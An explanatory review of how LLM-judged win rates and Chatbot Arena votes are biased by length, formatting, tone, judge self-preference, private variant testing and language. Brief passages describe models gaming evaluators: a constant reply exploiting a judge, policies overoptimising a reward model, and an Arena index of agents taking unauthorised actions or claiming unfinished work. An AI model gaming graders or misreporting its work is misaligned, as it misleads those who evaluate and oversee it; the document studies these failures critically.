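DPO improved the models at every size, but length exaggerated the improvement. Against the length-matched baseline, 53% to 67% of the gain in log odds remains, so length may account for a third to nearly a half of the improvement that AlpacaEval measured. In percentage points, 68% to 84% of the gain remains. This share is larger because all the models start from higher win rates against the length-matched baseline, where the same improvement in log odds adds more points.

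Like the judge, the reward models that Hu and colleagues tested scored longer replies higher. All ten gave detailed replies a higher average reward than standard ones, and standard ones a higher average than concise ones. Correcting the win rate for length doesn't stop training from making replies longer. Preventing that requires changing the reward.

### When a longer reply is better

A longer reply is better when the extra text gives the user something they need, such as a case that would break their code, the steps behind a result, or the rest of a list they asked for in full. It is worse when it repeats the question, adds warnings that don't apply, or buries a one-word answer. Hu and colleagues give an example of a buried answer, in response to a prompt about whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 Preview chose an answer with more than 575 words of reasoning, while people preferred the shorter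 one.

The length-controlled win rate can't make this distinction because each model has a single φ for all prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) makes a related point about best-of-n selection. A correction learned across a whole benchmark may work for a leaderboard but fail at choosing among several replies to one prompt, because the effect of length varies with the prompt.

People and judge models may also value length about equally. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared judge models' ratings with human ratings of the same texts. The judges rated longer texts higher, but this association effectively disappeared once the analysis accounted for the human ratings. Removing the effect of length from a judge's score can therefore also remove something people value, although the study doesn't show that the human graders were right to prefer longer texts.

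The right length for a response often depends on information that isn't in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. Someone listening to a voice assistant probably wants less than someone reading on a laptop. If the prompt doesn't settle the length, neither the raw nor the length-controlled win rate can reward a model for getting it right.

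The paper's solution is to add a word limit to 802 of the AlpacaEval prompts. Each limit is the length of the shortest reply that three strong models gave to the original prompt, and that reply is also the baseline. A reply over the limit loses automatically. The judge compares the other replies with the baseline without seeing the limit.

| Model | Replies over the limit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
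| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% |

Llama 3 70B comes first mainly because it keeps to the limit. Among replies within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% and Llama 43%, though the two sets of prompts differ. The benchmark therefore measures two skills together, writing a good reply and obeying a word limit. Users care about both, but a single win rate doesn't show which one a model lacks.

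### Lists, headings and other style

Dubois and colleagues corrected only for length. They name lists as another known source of bias and suggest correcting for it the same way, by adding a term to the regression. A term that depends on the difference in the number of list items between the two replies would preserve the properties of the win rate, because it changes sign when the replies swap places and is zero when the replies are identical.

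Without such a term, the other two terms absorb the effect of formatting. If a model's longer replies are the ones with lists, the length term absorbs some of the effect. If the model adds lists without writing more, the model term absorbs it, and the corrected score rises. Suppose the model from the worked example starts using lists in every reply, and the judge's preference for them adds 0.3 to the log odds. The model term rises from −0.2 to 0.1 and the length-controlled win rate from 45% to 52%, although the content hasn't improved. A policy could learn this during training as easily as it learns to write more.

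A length penalty makes other ways of raising the score more attractive, because it removes the easiest one. These can still be very effective. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% for a constant reply unrelated to the prompts.

### Self-preference and the choice of judge

Since GPT-4 Preview is both AlpacaEval's baseline and its judge, any preference for its own replies makes every other model's score too low. To look for such an effect, Dubois and colleagues repeated the evaluation with two other judges and kept GPT-4 Preview as the baseline. Each row gives one judge's win rates for the five models:

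| Judge | GPT-4 Preview | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | 50.0% | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0% | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges rank the five models in the same order, and neither Claude nor Mistral ranks itself above GPT-4 Preview. Dubois and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models.

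The scores themselves vary a lot by judge. Mistral Large scores 28.2% when Claude is the judge and 45.5% when it judges itself. Part of this gap is self-preference, and part is that Mistral Large gives every model a higher score. Compared with GPT-4 Preview, Mistral Large scores the other three models 4 to 10 points higher and itself 13 points higher. Claude scores the other three 3 to 10 points lower and itself 3 points higher. Both judges therefore favor their own outputs over those of other models. This bias matters little when ranking five models of very different ability, but more when comparing two versions of one model.

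Length correction doesn't stop judges from favouring themselves and related models. When *Play Favorites* added a length term to its regression, its estimates of this bias stayed virtually the same.

The size of an improvement can depend heavily on the judge even when no judge wrote any of the replies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter chat model with two generative reward models. One had learned only to pick the preferred reply. The other had also learned to give reasons like those of human annotators. They then compared the two trained policies on Arena-Hard 2.0, a benchmark of the same type as AlpacaEval with harder prompts, and had four models judge the comparison:

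| Judge | Policy trained with human reasons | Other policy | Ties | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% | 7.9% | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% | 7.4% | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 11.2% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.5% | 44.0% | 6.6% | 5.5 |

Every judge prefers the same policy, so the direction of the result is fairly reliable. But the measured improvement is large if Gemini 3 Pro is the only judge and small if Qwen3-Max-Thinking is. Verbosity is unlikely to explain the lead, because the winning policy wrote shorter replies during training.

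Arena-Hard 2.0 also has an optional length correction, which adds length to a Bradley-Terry regression. Like AlpacaEval's, it does not remove sampling error. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used this correction to compare two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained with a method for controlling length. On the hard prompts, they scored 17.3 and 16.6, with overlapping error intervals.

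Changing the judge can reverse the order of models of similar quality. Ayyagari had Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models judge ten chat models. On AlpacaEval, the two judges that disagreed most put about 3 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite order. On an earlier version of Arena-Hard, the number was about 13, mostly pairs in the middle of the ranking. Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings one would expect in advance, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held up in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held up with every judge.

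One of the reversals looks like self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. But a limit on reply length had cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, so the reversal could also have come from judges differing in how they treated incomplete answers.

A single judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. Ayyagari ran each judge ten times on identical inputs, with settings that should make the output repeatable. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 9.7% of AlpacaEval verdicts, compared with 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of this noise averages out over the whole benchmark. Ayyagari did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so Haiku's consistency is not evidence that it is the most accurate judge.

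## Chatbot Arena as the standard for win rates

AlpacaEval's ranking depends on the judge and the length correction, so only an outside standard can show which version to trust. That standard is Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on human votes. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard". They expect its voters to have biases of their own, but it was the largest public source of human comparisons. The close match between the two rankings is the main argument for trusting AlpacaEval.

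### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the Arena's public website types any prompt, reads two replies side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. English accounted for 77% of the conversations. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most votes are based on a single exchange, as in AlpacaEval.

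The ratings come from a Bradley-Terry model with one number per chat model instead of one per reply. On the Arena's scale, which follows the Elo ratings used in chess, a model with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

A model rated 10 points above another on Chatbot Arena is expected to win 51% of votes between them, rising to 64% at 100 points and 91% at 400. The ratings don't use a fixed baseline. A win against a strong model raises a rating more than a win against a weak one. The ratings also predict results for pairs of models that were never compared directly, if preferences are roughly transitive.

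Chiang and colleagues designed Chatbot Arena to favour pairs of models for which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval most, and they reweight the votes when calculating scores to correct for this uneven sampling. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

### What a correlation of 0.98 can hide

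Dubois and colleagues compared the two leaderboards in early 2024 on the 38 models that appeared on both. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled one. A bootstrap test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement from length control is not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level.

With $d_i$ as the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

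$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

With 38 models, a rank correlation of 0.98 means that a model's ranks on AlpacaEval and the Arena typically differ by about two places, and 0.94 means about four. If AlpacaEval reversed the order of the Arena's top five models but agreed on the rest, the ranks of those five would differ by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 places. The squares of these differences sum to 40, so the correlation would still be 0.996. Swapping first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list also gives 0.996. With only eight models, reversing the top five would lower the correlation to 0.52.

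The high correlation is therefore due in large part to the wide range of model quality. The March 2024 leaderboard ran from small open models that won 2% of comparisons to GPT-4 Preview at 50%, which helps explain how the raw win rate could have a 0.94 correlation with Chatbot Arena despite its sensitivity to verbosity.

Developers mostly use AlpacaEval for something else, which is to compare two checkpoints of one model. Suppose that a model's score, in log odds, is its true quality plus a bias from length, formatting and the judge's other tastes, and that the two are independent. If quality has a standard deviation of $s_q$ across the models and the bias has one of $s_b$, then

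$$\text{correlation of score with quality} = \frac{s_q}{\sqrt{s_q^2 + s_b^2}}.$$

With $s_q = 1$ and $s_b = 0.2$, the correlation is 0.98. A bias of 0.2 shifts a win rate near 50% by about 5 points. Checkpoints from one training run differ much less in quality, with $s_q$ perhaps 0.1. If $s_b$ stays at 0.2, the correlation drops to 0.45. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since training can push the bias steadily upward.

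AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena supports using it to tell roughly which class a new model belongs to. The correlation is very weak evidence that a 3-point gain after another round of preference training is real. Testing such a gain would require people to compare the checkpoints themselves, as in AlpacaFarm, where a 10-point gain with simulated judges disappeared when people judged.

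### Length, formatting and tone

The Arena's voters also like long, heavily formatted replies. In July 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked near the top, which surprised many users. The Interconnects article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes the high ranking to the model's use of lists and line breaks, and to how often its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused requests.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, introduced a correction known as style control. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry regression, for length in tokens and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature is a relative difference,

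$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B},$$

which LMSYS then normalises. A gap of 20 tokens matters a lot between replies of 20 and 40 tokens and hardly at all between replies of 500 and 520.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1, a reply one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer replies tend to contain more lists.

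The correction changed some ranks a lot. These are a few of the models in the overall ranking:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Preview | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

The Arena fits one length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits one for each. This largely avoids AlpacaEval's trouble with models whose replies are always long, because votes on other models help to estimate the effect. It requires assuming that voters value extra length equally whichever model wrote it. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A model that writes out its reasoning may produce replies that are both longer and more often correct, and the regression would attribute some of the benefit of correctness to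 length. The four features do not include refusals, the other half of the Interconnects explanation.

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena before Arena had style control, so the ranking they used as a standard still reflected voters' preference for longer answers. It's a little odd that correcting AlpacaEval for length brought it closer to that ranking. Perhaps AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Preview, favors length more than the voters do, or the models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard had already exploited the judge's preference. With a p-value of 0.07, the improvement could also be due to chance.

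Tone has a smaller effect than length. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) used a Gemini model to classify the tone of replies, then added tone and emoji count to the regression. Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. But with length and formatting controlled for, the coefficients for tone ranged only from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference. Under the new correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

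### Private testing and the Llama 4 submission

That version of Maverick had reached second place in early April 2025. Users were confused because the model they could download didn't seem that good. According to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, published an example in which Maverick answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis, without giving the time.

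Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 over the same three months. Providers didn't have to publish these results, so they could release the variant that did best and drop the others. The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

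Private testing works like best-of-n selection, with voters in place of the reward model. It can raise a rating through luck, since the top variant probably got some favorable votes by chance, and by selecting a variant that suits the voters better.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to measure how much scores vary by chance. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The site's operators, now called Arena, correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap. Each score has a margin of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a provider can exploit that noise by picking the best of many scores.

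The two sides disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report their simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the simulation, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated scores vary. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

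A rough calculation gives figures between these. If the 20-point margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would look about 22 points better than it is. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 would look about 14 points better, close to Arena's estimate. A 22-point gain raises the expected win rate against an equal model only from 50% to 53%, but it can move a model up many places when many models have similar scores.

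The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes come in after release. If a provider had tested more than 10 variants at once, Arena said it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Fresh votes don't remove the second effect, though. Singh and colleagues also submitted two variants of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably includes a real difference in how much voters liked them.

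Arena considers this kind of selection useful and, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, calls it "a positive thing" if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed with Arena's first reply because it did not address the hidden scores, which would have shown the public how well each company was doing. Arena's argument holds to the extent that voters prefer more helpful answers. If they also reward length and cheerfulness, private testing selects for those too, just as training against a biased reward model does.

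### Access to the Arena's data

Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Arena replied that open models account for 40.9%. Adding the 8.9% that Singh and colleagues list separately for fully open-source models brings their count to 38.6%, close to Arena's. A more serious complaint is that individual providers' shares are so uneven. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

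Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data, keeping the training budget fixed. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a judge model, so the result doesn't show how the model's rating with human voters would change.

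Arena's objection is sound, but it makes the experiment more relevant to AlpacaEval. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.986 between Arena-Hard and the Arena, close to AlpacaEval's 0.98. If the objection is right, a model's score on a test with that correlation can more than double without anyone knowing whether voters would notice the difference.

### The Arena in 2026

By August 2026 the text leaderboard had more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026). Claude Fable 5 led with 1,508 points, followed by two older Claude models with 1,504 and 1,502. OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked 18th with 1,482. By the formula above, Claude Fable 5 would beat GPT-5.6 Sol in about 54% of votes. Arena now publishes a range of ranks for each model alongside the single rank, which makes it easier to see how close the models are.

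Arena has also become a business. UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation* reports that it began selling evaluations to AI labs and other companies in September 2025 and had reached an annual revenue rate of $100 million by June 2026. Selling to developers of the kind it ranks is a conflict of interest, though not evidence that money has changed any rating. Arena's page *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that the ranking code is open, that part of the data is public, and that the leaderboard includes only models generally available to the public. This last rule is relevant to the complaint about Maverick.

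Some of Arena's newer measures go beyond votes. Mehr News reports that Arena added a factuality score in 2026, based on extracting checkable claims from replies and verifying them. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists an index of how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or claim to have finished work they haven't. The changelog also announces AutoEvals, which since July 2026 have ranked models using reward models trained on millions of Arena votes. Because a reward model does the grading in AutoEvals, a developer who trained a policy against a similar reward model would be training it on something very close to the final grade.

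*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues more broadly that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users on typical queries, not how well a model does in long tasks with real consequences. Conversations in the early Arena data averaged only 1.3 turns, which supports the point about long tasks. Arena has since opened separate leaderboards for coding and for agents (*Leaderboard Changelog*), but a good chat rating is still weak evidence of how well a model does sustained work.

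Voters have also become harder to please, though this seems to have affected the ratings less than one might expect. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters also chose "both are bad" more often over time, and differences in the type of prompt didn't explain the rise. But in 2024, when the data was densest, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

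This is good news for the Arena as a ranking, but it also shows how much a win rate can differ from satisfaction. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Across all battles, however, voters rejected both replies 19.4% of the time at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. Voters' expectations probably rose as the models improved.

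### Experts, facts and safety

Two groups have compared Arena votes with more careful human judgements and reached opposite conclusions. Chiang and colleagues report good agreement between the Arena's voters and expert raters. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which would be slightly worse than chance if each vote were a plain choice between two replies. That rate seems too high to be typical, unless the count includes ties, and Surge has a commercial interest because it sells expert labelling, the alternative to Arena votes. Its examples do show that replies with confident errors can win. In one, the winning reply attributed an invented line to Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*.

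Tests with known answers avoid the question of whose taste to trust. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the scores of eight leading models on two preference benchmarks and two collections of such tests, LiveBench and HELM:

| Pair | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
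| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Among models this close in ability, Arena-Hard's agreement with the Arena is well below the 98.6% that Singh and colleagues cite for it. The human voters also agree better with the fixed tests than the judge model does, so the judge may be adding errors. Eight models are too few to settle this, since the 95% interval around 0.81 runs from about 0.25 to 0.96 and the one around 0.40 includes zero.

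Feuer and colleagues then had the judge rate replies for correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness as well as overall. Across the models and four judges, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. This alone doesn't prove that style determines the overall score, because a judge that rates a reply highly overall may rate its style highly too.

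Their next experiment is more direct, because they changed only one model's replies. Changing one important fact in every reply lowered the Arena-Hard score by 13%, compressing the replies lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. A user with a medical question would presumably prefer a sarcastic answer to a wrong one. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have missed many of the errors, so a stronger judge might penalise them more.

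The comparison closest to a developer's use of win rates is between one model before and after preference training. Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They ran it on versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on three different datasets, before and after DPO. The changes, in points, were:

| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
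|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

In all three training runs, the Arena-Hard score rose and world knowledge fell. The changes in instruction following are all smaller than the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points on each score. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judge preferences don't correlate with these measures, but that is a little too strong for this table, since the largest gain on Arena-Hard came with the largest gain in safety. That could be a coincidence, because there were only three runs, all using DPO on the same preference data. A paper that reported only the win rate would include the 22.8-point gain but omit that the model became slightly worse at answering factual questions.

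## Aya: preference training in 23 languages, scored by a judge

Most early Chatbot Arena conversations were in English, so there were far fewer human votes for checking a win rate in Greek or Turkish. Researchers who train chat models in such languages often rely on a judge model alone. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) did so in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, where they applied preference training to Aya 23 8B, an open 8-billion-parameter chat model from the company Cohere. Aya 23 had already learned to chat in 23 languages through supervised fine-tuning, but it had never had preference training.

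### Directly written replies against translated ones

An earlier project, Okapi (2023), tried RLHF in 26 languages other than English. Its developers translated an extended version of Alpaca's instructions, sampled replies from their own models, translated the replies back into English and had ChatGPT rank them. They trained a separate model for each language. Multilingual models without preference training, including Aya 23, later outperformed Okapi's models. Dang and colleagues suspect that the translated data is the reason. Machine translation leaves an unnatural style, known as translationese, and translating one set of preference pairs into every language adds no variety.

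They still translated the prompts, about 50,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. For each prompt, they got one reply in English from Command, a Cohere model that is mainly proficient in English, and translated it into the other language. They got a second reply directly in that language from Command R+, which Cohere trained for multilingual use. A reward model then picked the better reply, and it rejected the translated one 91% of the time.

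Translationese therefore appears mostly in the rejected replies, and the policy learns to avoid it. But the two replies come from different models, so the policy may be learning to imitate Command R+ as much as to avoid translationese. The English pairs contain no translations, so Command's rejection rate in English would help separate the two effects, but Dang and colleagues don't report it.

### The reward model and the two training methods

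The reward model was Cohere's own and scored 88.2 on RewardBench, the fourth-best result at the time. It is multilingual in that it scored replies in 23 languages, but Dang and colleagues don't say which languages its training preferences were in.

They checked the reward model against GPT-4 Turbo on 512 pairs of replies per language, again from Command and Command R+. The two agreed on 87.3% of pairs on average, with 87.9% in English, 91.0% in Portuguese and 84.4% in Turkish. Agreement may have been high because Command R+ usually gave the better reply. If the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo each preferred Command R+ on 91% of these pairs too, they would agree on 0.91² + 0.09² = 84% of them even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the reward model can rank two similar replies in Turkish.

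Both training methods used the reward model's preferences. DPO trained offline on the fixed pairs, while RLOO trained online on two new replies to each prompt. RLOO also had a much weaker KL penalty (β = 0.01, against 0.5 for DPO), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online versus offline training.

### One, five and 23 training languages

For the main test, GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's replies with the original Aya 23's on 200 prompts per language. The prompts came from Dolly, a public set of instructions, and had no culture-specific references. Most were machine translations, which people had corrected in five of the languages. The judge could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. These are averages over all 23 languages:

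| Training languages | Training pairs | DPO: wins | DPO: wins minus losses | RLOO: wins | RLOO: wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 50,000 | 43.3% | 2.7 | 46.4% | 7.5 |
| Five | 50,000 | 43.8% | 4.7 | 54.4% | 18.6 |
| 23 | 50,000 | 47.0% | 9.9 | 54.0% | 16.0 |
| 23 | 230,000 | 50.2% | 11.2 | 53.4% | 16.4 |

If ties count as half a win, the best result rises from 54.4% to 59.3%, which is the fairer number to compare with win rates from benchmarks without ties.

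The 95% margin on wins minus losses is about 13 points for a single language. For the average across all 23 languages, it would be 2.7 points if the 4,600 verdicts were independent, but it is larger because every language uses the same 200 prompts. RLOO's improvement from one to five languages is probably real, but its small decline from five to 23 may be noise.

Dang and colleagues conclude that adding languages consistently improves multilingual performance. On these prompts, that held for DPO, but RLOO gained nothing beyond five languages. RLOO's win rate on news summaries in 15 languages did keep rising, from 58.0% with English data to 65.1% with five languages and 70.7% with 23.

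The five languages in the preference data were English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese. In the other 18, RLOO won 54.9% of comparisons and lost 35.5%, an improvement about as large as the average. English-only training transferred less, with 46.3% wins and 39.3% losses in the other 22 languages. DPO transferred little in either case. Aya 23 was already trained on all 23 languages, so these results don't show that preference training helps in a language the starting model handles poorly.

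RLOO also beat DPO on average in the judge's direct comparisons, for every data mixture. English was the exception among the languages. After English-only training, DPO won 46.5% of the English comparisons and RLOO won 37.5%.

The largest RLOO run got markedly worse after half a pass through the data, while every other run was best at the end of its two passes. Dang and colleagues suspect reward overoptimisation and suggest that the policy found languages and prompts on which the reward model was easy to exploit. That is plausible, but they don't show which languages deteriorated.

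### Win rates against other open models

| Opponent | Aya 23 before training | After RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 62.1% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 72.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 69.0% | 77.5% |

Most of Aya's lead existed before the preference training. These figures come from the run with 230,000 pairs, which had a 53.4% win rate against the original Aya 23. The 54.4% in the paper's abstract comes from the five-language run.

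The averages also hide large differences between languages. Against Llama 3, the trained Aya won 89.5% of comparisons in Hebrew and 89.0% in Korean, but only 37.5% in English, where it lost 59.0%. It lost to Mistral in English by a similar margin. The 23-language average would therefore be little help in choosing a model for Korean users and misleading in choosing one for English users.

### Reply lengths and other checks

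Dang and colleagues give lengths only for the summaries, which averaged 138 tokens for the original model, 171 for the best RLOO model and 234 for the best DPO model. RLOO's summaries were 24% longer than the original's, but the paper calls the two lengths similar and considers it unlikely that length explains RLOO's gain. The DPO results are better evidence for that conclusion, since DPO's summaries were 70% longer than the original's and still won much less often than RLOO's. The chat results have no length correction either, so we can't tell how much of the 54.4% came from longer responses.

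The models' scores barely changed on tests with fixed answers, so the judge preferred the new replies for something other than greater knowledge. Accuracy on general knowledge questions in several languages went from 48.2% to 48.0% after RLOO and 48.5% after DPO. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 36.6% to 35.1% after RLOO and 36.1% after DPO.

The paper includes no human evaluation of its own. To support the reliability of its judge, it cites earlier research that found a high correlation with human ratings in several languages.

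### Replies in the wrong language

A chat model sometimes answers a Korean question in English, and a judge that looks only at content might prefer the English answer. The Aya judge prompt guards against this by defining a good answer as one that is in the named language, does what the instruction asks, makes sense, and is grammatical and fluent. The judge writes a one-sentence comparison of the replies, then picks one or declares a tie.

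Judges do tend to favour English when nothing tells them otherwise. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, multiple-choice questions with one correct and one incorrect answer, one in English and the other in a different language. They measured the preference for English as

$$\text{accuracy when the correct answer is in English} - \text{accuracy when it is in the other language}.$$

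A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second has a preference of 20 points. Most judges preferred the English answer when the question was in English, but results varied by judge when the question was in the other language. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always preferred English answers, while M-Prometheus 14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, almost always preferred answers in the question's language. The answers were short, so the size of the preference may differ for full chat replies.

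A language rule can also raise a win rate a lot without any change in the content of the replies. Suppose the baseline answers 20% of Korean prompts in English and loses all of those, while the new model always answers in Korean but is otherwise equally good. The new model's win rate is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60%. Korean users benefit from the language of the replies rather than from better answers. The share of replies in the wrong language would show which had improved. Aya wins by a lot in Hebrew and Korean and loses in English, as would be expected if Llama 3 often answered in English or wrote poor Korean. Dang and colleagues don't report the languages of the replies, so their win rates don't show which explanation is right.

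### The same content judged in different languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether a judge's verdict depends on the language. They used five datasets with parallel content, covering 25 languages in total, and showed five judges the reference answer to each item in each language. The judges either marked the answer as correct or incorrect or graded it from 1 to 5. Since every answer was a reference answer, an ideal judge would have accepted all of them.

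They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which treats each language as a separate rater:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P$ is how often two languages get the same verdict and $P_e$ is how often they would by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no more than chance. Fu and Liu report an average of about 0.3. The values in their main table average 0.24 for the yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades.

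These numbers understate how consistent the judges were. On one set of reading questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. Because almost every verdict was a yes, chance agreement $P_e$ was already 95.4%, so the kappa implies that two languages got the same verdict 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa, 0.54 on summaries, but the same calculation gives only 79% agreement there.

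Judges' verdicts in Spanish and German matched their English ones fairly well, but on mathematics, Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its English ones barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.002). Larger judges weren't reliably more consistent across languages, and neither was Aya Expanse, despite its extensive multilingual training. With the simpler of two grading guides, asking GPT-4o to explain its grade raised its kappa on the reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32.

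A win rate depends on the judge recognising the better of two replies in the same language. The judge can be stricter in Telugu than in other languages, because the extra strictness lowers both replies' grades. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also tested whether judges could pick the better of two answers in the same language, using professionally translated questions in 15 languages. The seven judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of them were close to chance. Accuracy fell more on the humanities and social sciences than on mathematics and engineering.

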